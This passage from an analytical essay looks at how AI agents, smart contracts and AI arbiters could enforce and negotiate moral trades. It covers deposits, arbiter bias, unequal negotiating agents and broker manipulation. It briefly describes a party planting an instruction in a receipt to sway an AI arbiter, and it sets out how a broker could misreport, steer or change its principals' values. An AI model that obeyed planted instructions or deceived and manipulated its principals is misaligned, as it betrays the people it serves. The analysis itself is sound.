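The weakest device is the prospect of dealing again. Suppose a kept deal is worth 80 points a round, as in that model, and the honest side walks away for good once it detects a breach. If *d* is the chance of detection, a player should stay honest when the chance of another round is above

60/(60 + 80*d*).

To deter a breach, the chance of meeting again must be at least 45 percent if the other side detects 90 percent of breaches, and at least 79 percent if it detects 20 percent. Two donors who trade only at presidential elections can hardly be that sure of meeting again in four years.

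AI agents could help by splitting a deal into small parts. The donors could each redirect $10 a week for ten weeks, instead of $100 at once, and stop at the first breach. Cheating in any one week would gain only 6 points and put the remaining weeks at risk. Few people would bother to make and check ten payments, but software can do both easily. The last week is still a weak point because nothing later depends on it, and if both sides expect cheating in week ten, they have less reason to be honest in week nine. A small deposit covering a single week solves this. Splitting suits donations and diets, but it doesn't work for a single vote, which can't be divided.

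Cheats who get a bad reputation can also lose deals with other people. A broker could record which promises each member kept or broke. This would give a foundation that makes hundreds of deals a reason to keep its promises, but not someone who wants to trade only once. Cheats may also return under a new name, which is especially easy for AI agents because they can copy, split and merge. *How to Count AIs*, a law article, proposes a legal entity called an "algorithmic corporation", which humans would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name, so an agent that acted through one would have something to lose if it cheated.

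### Deposits

A deposit works even between strangers who will never meet again. The rule is

chance of detection × deposit > temptation to cheat.

If a party would gain 60 points by breaking the deal and counts a lost dollar as one point, deterring cheating requires a deposit of about $67 when the verifier catches 90 percent of cheats, and more than $300 when it catches 20 percent.

The size also depends on where the forfeited money goes. In the donation model, a player at intensity 1 values a dollar to the parks at 40 cents, so forfeiting a dollar there is a net loss of only 60 cents. Forfeiting a dollar to the opposing party is worse, because the player loses the dollar and is also harmed when the other side spends it.

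| Who receives a forfeited deposit | Minimum at 90% detection | Minimum at 20% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Someone the player doesn't care about | $67 | $300 |
| Public parks | $111 | $500 |
| The opposing party | $33 | $150 |

The arrangement in the last row gives the opponent a reason to make false accusations, so it makes sense only if someone neutral decides whether a breach took place.

Honest players also lose deposits when a verifier makes mistakes. If it wrongly accuses a fraction *f* of them, honesty protects the deposit less well, so the deposit has to be above 60/(*d* − *f*). With 90 percent detection and 10 percent false alarms, the minimum is $75, and an honest player expects to lose $7.50 of it. If detection falls to 20 percent, the minimum rises to $600 and the expected loss to $60, which uses up most of the 80 points the deal was worth. If false alarms then rise to 12 percent,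 the expected loss exceeds the deal's value, and honest players should stay away. Reducing false accusations can therefore matter as much as improving detection.

### Automated contracts

Somebody has to hold the deposits, and neither side will want the other to do it. One option is a *smart contract*, a program on a blockchain, which is a ledger that many computers keep in identical copies. The program can hold the deposits in its own account. When someone sends it a payment or a message, the computers all run its code on that input and reject any ledger entry that doesn't match the result. Nobody, not even the program's author, can stop a payment that the code triggers unless the code allows it.

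Rebecca and Christopher could use one like this:

1. They agree on the code, which contains Oxfam's account and a deadline.
2. Each sends the program $1,000 in a digital currency tied to the dollar.
3. If both payments arrive by the deadline, the program sends $2,000 to Oxfam.
4. If only one arrives, the program returns it.

Neither party has to pay first and trust the other to follow, because both payments take place on the ledger. The program can't check Rebecca's other bank accounts, what Paul eats or how anyone votes. For such facts it depends on an *oracle*, an outside source that sends it signed messages. The sealed verifier that reads Paul's grocery records could serve as one. Every three months it would send a YES or a NO, and each YES would release a quarter of his deposit, so the contract would be only as reliable as the verifier.

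Deposits might be legally risky for vote swappers, since the US court ruling that protected them applied to swaps in which no money changed hands.

A harder problem is that no contract covers every case. Paul's doctor might tell him to eat liver for his anemia. A restaurant might put chicken stock in a vegetable soup, or a company might start selling meat grown from cells. Victoria might lose her job, so that 1 percent of her income comes to nothing. Paul and Victoria could write a clause for each of these, but they would think of some too late. Lawyers deal with this by using words such as "reasonable", which ordinary code can't apply. Arbitrators still handle disputes over smart contracts. In July 2026 the American Arbitration Association, a nonprofit that runs private dispute resolution, created a panel for them (*AAA® Launches Web3 Panel for Blockchain, Smart Contract and Digital Asset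 Disputes*, 2026).

Victoria and Paul could combine code with judgment by putting the deposits in an account with three keys, any two of which release the money. Each of them would hold one key and an arbiter would hold the third. They would need the arbiter only if they disagreed. It would then side with one of them, but it could never take the money by itself.

### AI arbiters

A language model can apply a vague term like "reasonable", and it could settle a minor dispute for a few cents. Fin Moorhouse considers a more ambitious use in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026). Two people, Ava and Ben, make a deal that depends on an unsolved question, such as whether there are objective moral facts. They choose a model, perhaps a future one, from a developer they both roughly trust. They agree on the exact wording of the question, the date on which to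 ask it, and the tests of fairness, openness and rigor that the model must pass first. On that date, the model reviews the state of the debate, does its own reasoning, and decides for Ava or Ben or declares the deal void. They can add a clause that lets a later model cancel the deal if it finds that they were unwise to make it.

In one of Moorhouse's examples, Ava thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. If that view is right, she believes, resources can do 100 times as much good as they otherwise would. Ben has no strong moral view. Each will have 50 units of resources. Ben promises Ava all of his if the view proves correct, and she promises him 6 of hers if it doesn't. If both keep their promises, Ben's expected holdings rise from 50 units to 50.4, and Ava's expected impact rises from 545 to about 1,040.

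These figures assume that the arbiter is always right. If it is wrong 1 percent of the time, whatever the truth is, Ben expects slightly less than 50 units and should refuse. Ava can make the deal worthwhile for him by offering more. Even with an error rate of 10 percent, she could offer 11 units instead of 6 and still expect an impact of about 980. Random mistakes are tolerable when a deal creates this much value. A hidden bias is worse, because if only Ben knows that the chosen model nearly always rejects Ava's view, he can collect her units at almost no risk.

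Moorhouse thinks AI systems could make good arbiters because they have no personal ties to the parties, their biases may be easier to audit than a human's, and they can build up a record on similar questions. Moorhouse also concedes that the parties would have to negotiate the choice of model and the wording. Recent experiments suggest that these choices could decide the case.

### How consistent and fair are AI judges?

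In the best-known AI arbitration system, a human still makes the final decision. In *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the American Arbitration Association announced a tool for construction disputes between two parties who submit everything in writing. Its developers trained it on arbitrators' reasoning from more than 1,500 cases, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). The association's web page *AI Arbitrator* describes the procedure. The tool summarizes each side's claims and evidence, and the parties correct the summaries. It then analyzes the main issues and drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and issues the final award. The parties never see the draft or the analysis behind it.

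The association advertises savings of 20 to 25 percent in time and 35 to 45 percent in cost. But *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, notes that the tool had produced no awards by March 2026, partly because both sides must agree to use it. Once a dispute has begun, the side with the weaker case may prefer a slow and expensive process, so Victoria and Paul should agree on an arbiter when they make the deal.

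In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had already decided in an earlier study. The judges were somewhat influenced by how sympathetic the defendant seemed, while GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's summary of a lecture by Eric Posner, describes a second experiment in which human judges and AI models decided which jurisdiction's law applied to a case. The human judges disagreed and sometimes made errors, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes.

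Posner regards this rigidity as a possible weakness, since law students judge the same way and few people would want them as judges. For moral trades it is mostly a strength, because Victoria and Paul disagree about right and wrong and will want an arbiter that keeps to their terms and doesn't decide which of them deserves to win. But keeping to the terms doesn't help when they are open to interpretation.

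*Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) tested six recent models on whether Korean support conversations complied with written rules. In 36 cases, a client only hinted at a circumstance that called for an exception. Depending on the model, 43 to 92 percent of verdicts followed the literal wording. Claude Sonnet 5.5 followed it more often when the rules were in Korean (78 percent) than in English (65 percent). Yet each model mostly gave the same verdict when the researchers repeated a request. If the deal allows meat for "medical need" and Paul says only that his doctor is worried about his iron, one model may excuse him every time and another may fine him every time.

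An AI arbiter's verdict can also depend on how the dispute is described. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models on 2,939 personal conflicts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Small changes, such as removing a sentence, altered 7.5 percent of the verdicts, about as many as changed with no edit at all. Retelling the same conflict from a different point of view altered 24.3 percent. The format of the question had an even larger effect. In a smaller sample, two structured ways of asking produced the same verdict only about two-thirds of the time. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more consistent. Even so, an arbiter should read one statement of facts that both sides have approved, and should answer in a format they chose before the dispute.

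In *LLMs on Trial*, the largest study of bias, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) changed one detail at a time in Chinese criminal court records, such as the defendant's gender or whether the court broadcast the trial online. On average, the model's sentence changed in more than 15 percent of cases. Fourteen of 15 models showed significant biases, which often resembled those of human judges, and newer models were no fairer than older ones. Most of the models were small or medium-sized and did no step-by-step reasoning.

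Human judges are easy to improve on in some respects. *Man and machine* (2026) reviews evidence that they favor their own groups and are swayed by irrelevant numbers, and that asylum decisions vary enormously between judges even when cases are assigned at random. But AI models aren't less biased in every way. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found that they were less influenced by prestige than people are, but more inclined to think well of victims. That second bias could matter in a broken moral trade, where both sides may present themselves as the victim.

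Victoria and Paul could adapt the method of Hu and colleagues to test an arbiter before they sign. They would invent 100 disputes and submit each one twice, swapping the moral views the second time, so that the accused is first the vegetarian and then the meat eater. If the model's verdicts often changed, it would be judging their views rather than their conduct. They could also appoint three models from different developers and follow the majority. If each model was right 80 percent of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 90 percent of the time, although models trained on similar data will share some errors.

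An arbiter also has to listen to arguments without siding with whoever argues best. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, call this a basic tension in judging and cite research in which larger models and models that reason step by step were harder to persuade. That is reassuring for a party with a weak advocate, but a judge that nobody can persuade is no use in a case the contract doesn't cover.

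### What courts will and won't enforce

Courts could back up some of these arrangements. Ord points out that no court will force Paul to change his diet, but that courts also won't force an actor who has signed a contract to make the film. The actor has to pay for the breach instead, and Paul's deposit serves the same purpose as that payment.

The law may limit the size of a deposit, since American courts generally refuse to enforce an agreed penalty that is far out of proportion to the harm. In the donation model, a cheated player ends up 140 points worse off than if the other side had kept the deal. A $67 deposit is well below that loss, but a $300 deposit is more than twice the loss and could look like a punishment. By allowing smaller deposits, better verification would make them easier to defend in court as well as to afford.

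Promises of future income are harder to enforce. Moorhouse writes that in most countries with English-style common law, people generally can't sign away income from a contract that doesn't exist yet, and the law restricts even the sale of guaranteed future income to protect people from themselves. Escrow doesn't help, because people can't deposit money they don't have yet. Victoria can avoid the problem by depositing a year's donations at a time, but Ava and Ben may not be able to if their deal concerns a fortune they expect advanced AI to create. If governments auctioned the new resources, the two could put today's money in escrow and let the winner bid with it. If they gave the resources away instead, today's money might be too small a stake to matter.

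Judges may also reject an AI arbiter's decision. In April 2026, the Quebec Superior Court annulled an arbitral award in which an AI tool had invented every legal citation. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) interprets the ruling as allowing AI to assist an arbitrator but not to drive the decision. Arbitration Matters' *Québec* instead emphasizes that the court asked whether the arbitrator had followed the procedure the parties chose. On that reading, a court might be more likely to uphold an AI arbiter's decision if the contract openly names the AI as arbiter.

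American law is just as unsettled. In Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), the law professor Amy Schmitz doubts that an award is enforceable under federal law if no human signs off on it. The California Senate voted in January 2026 for a bill that would stop arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI. An arbiter that holds a key to the deposits can carry out its verdict without a court, but the loser could still sue to get the money back.

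### Agents that bind their own side

Moorhouse also describes AI systems that would hold the people they represent to a deal. Victoria might give an agent control of a savings account and tell it to donate every month for as long as Paul keeps his promise, even if she later orders it to stop. A smart contract could do much the same with money she had already deposited. An AI agent could use more judgment, for example by withholding one month's donation after a minor lapse instead of ending the deal.

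It is hard to convince Paul that the agent would refuse Victoria. He can read its instructions, but he can't be sure how it would respond to a clever plea from her, and she could have her salary paid into another account. Moorhouse acknowledges that each side still has to check on the other, now by checking the other's enforcer. An agent that ignores its owner is also dangerous if the owner has good reasons to change course, and the same device can carry out threats as reliably as promises. Victoria and Paul's original deal let either of them leave at any time. A reasonable compromise is an agent that lets its owner leave after a notice period and for a fixed fee.

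Software agents that can read each other's code have another way to make commitments. In the donation deal, the Democrat's agent could run the program "redirect the money if the other agent's program is identical to this one; otherwise, give it to the party". If the Republican's agent runs the same program, both redirect. If one side switches to a program that cheats, the programs no longer match and the other agent gives its money to its own party, so the cheater gains nothing. The agents don't need to trust each other or rely on an outsider to punish cheating.

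Requiring an exact match is fragile, since a single extra space would ruin the deal. A more robust program redirects the money 5 percent of the time regardless of what the other agent does. Otherwise it simulates the other agent's decision and copies it. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one of the simulations hits the 5 percent case and redirects. All the others copy that choice, so both agents redirect. An agent that always cheats gains 140 points in the 5 percent case and nothing otherwise, for an average of 7, compared with the 80 it could have had.

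This works well for short programs, but a large language model's decisions depend on billions of numbers that nobody can read like code. The other side would have to run copies of the model and hope that it behaves the same way in the real deal. Each side also needs proof that the program it inspected is the one in use, which attestations from a sealed environment could provide. Finally, an agent can commit only what it controls, so Paul's agent can bind his donations but not what he eats.

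### A jointly built enforcer

If neither side trusts the other's agent, they can build one together. For example, a gun rights group and a gun control group could set up a clearing house that holds donors' deposits, pairs donors from opposite sides and judges disputes. Both groups would choose and test the model, and neither could change it without the other's consent. The cost would be hard to justify for one pair of donors but not for thousands. The clearing house's powers would need to be narrow and written down, because an enforcer that can seize deposits for any reason is more dangerous to its members than a dishonest trading partner.

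States have the most to gain from a joint enforcer because there is no court above them. In Moorhouse's example, the United States and China each have an even chance of controlling 10,000 units of resources and will otherwise be left with 1. If each mainly cares about the order of magnitude of its resources, the gamble is worth only as much to it as a guaranteed 100 units, so both should much prefer a treaty that gives them 5,000 each. But whichever country pulls ahead will want to break the treaty. They could try to grow in step so that no single breach is decisive, or jointly create a military force controlled by AI systems that are bound to the treaty. In the past, such a force would have been the most valuable thing in the world to capture, but Moorhouse thinks a jointly designed AI could be tamper-proof in principle. He is unsure but more hopeful than not that some mix of these methods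 would work.

### Attacks on enforcers

Requiring several keys doesn't make an enforcer tamper-proof. In February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, and the FBI blamed North Korea. Moving the money required approval from several people, but the hackers had altered the web page where the approvers reviewed transactions. The approvers saw a routine transfer and unknowingly signed a transaction that let the hackers take the money.

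How much money an enforcer can safely hold depends on what an attack costs, and AI tools that find security flaws could make attacks cheap. Suppose an attack costs $200. At 90 percent detection, the two deposits behind a $100 donation swap add up to $134, less than the cost of the attack. A platform with 10,000 such deals would hold more than $1.3 million, so a thief could spend thousands of times the $200 and still make a profit. Separate accounts for each deal would help, provided that one stolen password didn't open them all.

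A dishonest party might be able to manipulate the arbiter without breaking in. The arbiter has to read whatever evidence the two sides submit, and Paul could hide an instruction to rule in his favor in a grocery receipt. With the three-key account, he already holds one key and would only have to fool the arbiter to get the second. The safest design limits the arbiter to reading evidence in an agreed format and returning one of three verdicts, while a separate program with fixed limits makes the payment.

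The platform could also hold every payment for three days so that people have time to notice a theft. But someone would need the power to stop payments, and that person could also block honest ones. The parties could require two out of three trustees to agree, with each side choosing one and those two choosing the third. This would bring back some of the cost and delay that AI was supposed to remove. It is probably worth it for a clearing house with a million dollars in deposits, but not for Rebecca and Christopher, who can send $2,000 to Oxfam in a single transaction without leaving a deposit that someone could steal.

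## What happens when one side has the better negotiator?

A deal can leave both sides better off and still give one of them nearly all the benefit. Suppose Victoria would donate up to $1,000 to poverty charities if Paul eats no meat for a year, and Paul would agree if she donated at least $200. Any donation between those amounts is better than no deal by both their moral views, which leaves $800 to bargain over. Victoria gains more if she keeps more of that money, while Paul wants more of it to go to the poor.

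### How bargaining power divides the surplus

Nash's bargaining rule picks the donation *x* that maximizes the product of the two gains:

(1,000 − *x*) × (*x* − 200).

The rule sets the donation at $600, which gives each side a gain of $400. If a side has another option, the rule counts only what that side gains beyond it. Suppose Victoria can afford only one deal, and another meat eater would stop eating meat for $500. She could then gain $500 without Paul, so her term shrinks to (500 − *x*) and the donation falls to $350.

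Nash assumed equally skilled bargainers. A common extension raises Victoria's gain to the power *w* and Paul's to the power 1 − *w*, where *w* is her share of the bargaining power. If neither has other options, she gets a fraction *w* of the $800.

| Situation | Victoria donates | Her gain | Paul's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal skill, no other options | $600 | $400 | $400 |
| Another seller asks $500 | $350 | $650 | $150 |
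| Another buyer offers Paul $500 | $750 | $250 | $550 |
| Victoria's agent has 90% of the bargaining power | $280 | $720 | $80 |

Paul should still accept $280, because he prefers it to no deal. But the cost of his weak agent falls on poverty charities rather than on him. They get $320 less than they would have if the agents had been equally good.

Patience is part of negotiating skill. In a model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, two sides take turns offering ways to split a surplus. If each round of delay multiplies the value of a dollar by *a* for the side that makes the first offer and by *b* for the other side, the first side gets (1 − *b*)/(1 − *ab*) of the surplus. That is 94 percent if *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.4, but only 16 percent if the numbers are reversed. People who see a harm as urgent may therefore get worse terms than those in no hurry.

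Poverty also weakens a bargaining position. Krier gives the example of a farmer who needs cash now and so sells pollution rights cheaply to a rich factory. If moral trades with money become common, rich buyers may find that poor people charge the least for changing how they live.

### Experiments with unequal agents

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had AI agents haggle over real products, including electronics, vehicles and real estate. Nine models each played buyer and seller against every model, over 50 products and five budget levels. The researchers then compared deings between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, a strong model at the time, with deals in which GPT-3.5 or a small Qwen model replaced one of them. Weak sellers sold their products for 9.5 percent less on average, and weak buyers paid about 2 percent more. The sellers' profits fell by a larger percentage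 than their prices. For example, a seller who pays $80 for an item and sells it for $90.50 instead of $100 loses nearly half the profit.

Many buyers' agents revealed their budgets, and the sellers aimed their prices at those figures. Agents with generous budgets also bargained less hard, and the average discount was almost 9 percentage points smaller with the highest budget than with the lowest. Victoria might do better to give such an agent a limit well below $1,000. The experiment had no human buyers or sellers, so it could not test whether people notice they have a weak agent.

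Anthropic's *Project Deal* tested this. In December 2025, 69 employees each received $100 and an agent to trade their belongings. Four versions of the market ran in parallel, but only one led to real exchanges. In two versions, each person's agent was randomly assigned to run on either Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. These differences were large, given a median price of $12. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and for $38 when Haiku did.

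Participants then ranked their results from all four versions without knowing which model had represented them. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one of the mixed markets and Haiku in the other. Of these, 17 ranked the Opus result higher and 11 the Haiku result. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated individual deals at 4.05 with Opus and 4.06 with Haiku. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. The fairness ratings support this, but the rankings are weaker evidence. With only 28 people, the true share who prefer the Opus result could plausibly be anywhere from slightly under half to almost 80 percent.

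In the follow-up, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each offered a book, and their agents traded for something they would enjoy reading. The researchers reran the markets dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. Reruns can't show whether owners would notice that they had a worse agent. The markets fell short mainly because agents knew too little about the people they represented. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its owner's on 61 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. An agent that knows its owner well may therefore have an advantage over another agent running on the same model.

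Another experiment suggests that the more capable model is not always the better negotiator. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini, it kept 65 percent of the surplus and made an average profit of $931. When GPT-5-mini sold to GPT-5.2, it kept 48 percent and made $680. But general ability predicted results poorly when the models came from different companies. Alibaba's highly capable Qwen3-Max kept only 27 percent of the surplus when it sold to the leading models from OpenAI and Google.

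Patience had a bigger effect than the choice of model. Bargaining theory predicted that buyers would get about 91 percent of the surplus when they were much more patient than the seller, and 13 percent when they were much less patient. The AI buyers got 71 and 40 percent. These splits were closer to even than the theory predicted, which partly protected the weaker side. These agents had no human principals either, so there was nobody to notice a bad deal.

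Agents can also fail to use a strong position. The models in *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) tended to concede more when they had a good alternative to the deal and less when they had a bad one. If Victoria's agent made this mistake, it might agree to donate $600 for Paul's promise even though another meat eater had offered the same promise for $500.

### What carries over to moral trade

A seller who suspects that an agent sold a bike too cheaply can look up what similar bikes cost, but Paul can't look up the price of a year without meat. He knows only that $280 is more than the $200 he would have accepted, so the deal may look like a success to him. He will also see only one set of results, while the participants in *Project Deal* could compare four.

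A platform could help by publishing what people have been paid for similar promises. If most got between $450 and $650, Paul could see that his agent had done badly. He would need to read the figures carefully, though, because people who were about to give up meat anyway may have accepted almost nothing.

An uneven split doesn't necessarily make the world worse. If Victoria saves $320 and gives it to an animal charity, she will think this is better than an even split, while Paul will think it is worse. But if one side routinely has better agents, its moral views will have more influence merely because it has better software.

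This matters more when the two sides have to share a single policy. In Tomasik's race between deep ecologists and animal welfarists, each camp expects 50 points without a deal. By Nash's rule and Tomasik's formula, equally skilled negotiators would agree on about 61 points for the welfarists and 63 for the ecologists. If the welfarists had 90 percent of the bargaining power, they would get about 69 and the ecologists 53. The ecologists would still sign, but they would get 10 points less than in the equal deal while the welfarists would get only 8 more, and the loss might last as long as the policy.

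### Parties who have no negotiator

Suppose a climate campaigner pays Paul to give up beef, and he eats chicken instead. His emissions fall and his favorite charities get more money, so both parties think the world is better. But it takes more than a hundred chickens to provide as much meat as one cow, so his meals now require many more animals. Nash's formula has no term for the chickens, because the deal doesn't need their consent. More skillful agents for Paul and the campaigner wouldn't change this, and might find more deals of the same kind.

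An AI advocate could examine proposed deals on behalf of animals or future people. It might warn the campaigner about the chickens, and the campaigner might then ask for a promise that covers all meat. But warnings will do little if the parties don't care. An advocate with a veto would be more effective, but it would give great power to whoever wrote its instructions. Animals also can't correct an advocate that misunderstands their interests, and people disagree about how much those interests matter, which is why they need moral trade.

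Giving the animals' advocate a limited budget may be better than giving it a veto. The advocate could then offer Paul another $50 to replace the beef with beans. The money would have to come from people who already care about animals, so the advocate would make these donations go further without giving animals any bargaining power. Representing future people is even harder, since a deal made today may affect who will exist and what they will value.

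### Could cheap agents narrow the gap?

Bargaining is already unequal without AI because rich people and large organizations can hire lawyers, lobbyists and professional negotiators. Shahidi and colleagues note that human agents often charge a percentage of the deal, and that the best ones are scarce and can be very expensive when one side's gain is the other's loss. Good AI agents are less scarce because a company can run many copies of them. They could give an occasional trader the bargaining power of a frequent one by learning from millions of past transactions.

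Krier argues that agents will become so cheap that differences in wealth will matter little, much as a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. Agents could also help weak parties join forces. In Krier's example, the agents of 10,000 residents instantly form a coalition and name one price for accepting a factory's pollution. If meat eaters such as Paul and the rival who asked for $500 also bargained together, Victoria could no longer use one against the other.

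But a billionaire can rent a thousand agents even if each is no better than Paul's. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) defines its subject as unequal power and outcomes caused by differences in access to agents, their quality and their number. A buyer with many agents could collect offers from every possible seller and use each good offer to bargain with the others. A reader of Krier's essay at the Cosmos Institute worried that AI agents may differ in intelligence far more than people do.

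When Liang and Xu let GPT-5.2 reason more before making its moves, the negotiations became shorter, but the division of the surplus didn't change. If this holds more widely, paying for extra computing time may not get a side better terms once both sides have a good model.

Cheap agents could also make poor people better off while widening the gap between them and the rich. If Paul would otherwise make no moral trade, even a weak agent that gains him $80 leaves him better off, although Victoria gains $720. Over many deals, differences like this could concentrate resources in fewer hands. Forethought argues that the gains from moral trade are greater when more people share power, so inequality could eventually leave everyone with fewer good trades to make.

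### Possible remedies

A platform could require each side to disclose which model its agent uses. No experiment seems to have tested whether this would help. Paul could respond to a stronger opponent by upgrading his agent or refusing to haggle, but the model's name might mislead him. In Liang and Xu's experiments, someone who feared Qwen3-Max as a seller because of its general ability would have been wrong. A record of the terms each agent usually gets in a given role would be more useful.

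Disclosing more about the deal itself has mixed effects. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) scored trades between AI agents with a version of Nash's product. Full information raised the scores of every combination of models when there was little surplus to share, but lowered some scores when there was a lot.

Governments or charities could instead provide everyone with a good basic agent. Krier compares this to public defenders and suggests vouchers or a universal allowance of computing power. Moral trades might not qualify for the vouchers, which Krier would reserve for matters such as health care and democratic participation. Rich people could also still buy a better agent. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions a proposal to give agents credentials so that they deal only with others of similar ability. This would protect Paul from stronger agents, but it would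 also reduce the number of possible trading partners, who are already hard to find.

A simpler rule is to require both sides to use the same model, but this doesn't guarantee an even split. When Liang and Xu put the same model on both sides, buyers got 38 percent of the surplus with GPT-5.2 and 91 percent with Alibaba's best model. Either Victoria or Paul could be described as the buyer, so the choice of label might decide the price. A platform could run the negotiation twice, with the labels reversed, and average the results. If the buyer's share of the surplus were 91 percent, the two donations would be $272 and $928, which average $600. Averaging would not help if one agent knew its principal much better than the other agent knew its own.

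Developers could also restrain strong agents. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Anthropic has consulted law firms about how they defend a client without crushing the other side. Clients may be reluctant to accept such restraint if they expect the other side's agent to show none.

Fixed exchange rates take the price out of the negotiation. If every year without meat costs $600, even a skilled agent can't get it for $280. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) offers some indirect support for this approach. It compared free negotiation between AI agents with formal matching rules, and concluded that their markets need designed rules to prevent failures. Results came closest to what the designers intended under rules that gave participants no reason to lie.

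A fixed rate prevents some deals that would benefit both sides. In the earlier example of a buyer and a seller with private values between $0 and $100, a fixed price of $50 would achieve 75 percent of the possible gains, compared with about 84 percent under the best possible bargaining procedure. For small, standard trades, that loss seems acceptable in exchange for removing most of the better negotiator's advantage. The two sides could still argue over other terms, such as whether fish counts as meat, and someone would still have to set the rate.

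Unusual deals may need a neutral mediator, because separate agents for each side can miss good terms even when they seem to negotiate well. In *Mind or Message?* (2026), AI agents reached agreement in 96 percent of 160 negotiations, but the average deal lost 20.5 percent of the joint value available. In 77 percent of deals, the agents missed the best result on an issue where both sides wanted the same thing. They did only 3.7 percentage points better than the average package that both sides would have accepted. A mediator that knew both sides' priorities could easily have found the shared preference.

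Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026), in *Worse Together*, found further evidence for using one shared agent. They gave simulated users everyday tasks with shared resources, such as a computing budget or a group food order. In all four environments, groups did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. The tasks were coordination problems, however, and the study did not test whether a shared agent would protect a weak bargainer from a strong one.

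A mediator could apply Nash's rule directly and propose $600. But if Paul claimed his minimum was $500 instead of $200, the same rule would give $750. Each side might then use a private agent to decide what to tell the mediator, and the better agent would regain some of its advantage. The mediator would also learn the most Victoria would give and the least Paul would accept, so both would need to be sure it wasn't working for the other side.

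## Could the broker manipulate the people it serves?

A mediator that knows the most Victoria would donate and the least Paul would accept could abuse that knowledge without working for either of them. It might be after a commission, a quick deal or a high score on its owner's measures. A broker can fail its principals in four ways:

| Failure | How it might look in Victoria and Paul's deal |
|---|---|
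| Misreporting | The broker tells Victoria that Paul loves steak, though he has said he is about to give up meat |
| Steering | The broker recommends a charity that pays the broker's owner a fee |
| Changing values | The broker talks Victoria into caring more about animals so that she will pay more |
| Being manipulated | Paul's agent feeds Victoria's broker an invented history of meat eating |

Misreporting is easiest when the broker talks to each side alone, as human mediators often do. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) describes an AI system that prepares all the negotiators for their talks in simultaneous private meetings. Private meetings can help people speak openly, but neither side can check what the mediator tells the other. Suppose a broker takes 10 percent of whatever Victoria donates. Under an even split of her deal with Paul, she would donate $600 and the broker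 would earn $60. If the broker falsely tells her that Paul won't accept less than $900, it can earn $90.

### Why changing values is a special danger

A broker can make any moral trade look good by changing the parties' moral views, because the trade counts as a gain only by those views. The parties have no outside check on the deal, whereas someone who lets a salesperson talk them into a bad car will find out when it breaks down.

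Donor A, from the market in opposing donations, thinks their side achieves twice as much with a dollar as the other side does, and values a dollar to a neutral charity at a third of a dollar to the cause. A should therefore accept a trade only if the other side redirects at least 80 cents to the charity for each dollar A redirects. If the best offer is 60 cents, A considers redirecting $1,000 as bad as taking $167 from the cause. If the broker then persuades A that a dollar to the charity is worth 50 cents to the cause, A will consider the same deal as good as an extra $100 for the cause. A would be sincerely pleased with the deal, so a customer survey would not reveal a problem.

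A broker can persuade A without manipulating A. If A has underestimated what the charity achieves, for example, accurate evidence would improve A's judgment. But a broker with a deal to close has an incentive to mention only the evidence that favors the deal, so it can mislead A without saying anything false.

The change can also be slow and unplanned. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) warns that long use of an assistant can shift people's preferences toward whatever the system can satisfy most easily, even though each reply looks helpful on its own. This is a problem for Obadia's (2026) hope, in ARIA's programme thesis, that agents will be faithful representatives that keep aligning themselves to our preferences. An agent that has changed its principal's values will treat the new values as its instructions.

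### How easily can chatbots change people's minds?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. The researchers told the models to argue for a particular position, and participants rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100. A conversation lasted about nine minutes and moved the average rating by 9.4 points compared with a control group. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who disagreed at first.

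Personal information about the participants added less than one point. Giving many facts, or apparent facts, worked best. Models told to provide facts and evidence were 27 percent more persuasive than models simply told to persuade, but they were also less accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was accurate 62 percent of the time under those instructions and 78 percent under others. The false claims may only be a by-product, since telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. A broker could therefore misinform its principals just by trying hard to convince them.

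These models were trying to persuade, which an honest broker might never do. People can also change a survey answer without giving anything up. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses the second objection. In its last experiment, AI raised more than three times as much real money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did. Many donation swaps would end with both sides giving to a charity like that one. However, the donors were not giving up a cause they already supported, and persuading people to do that may be much harder.

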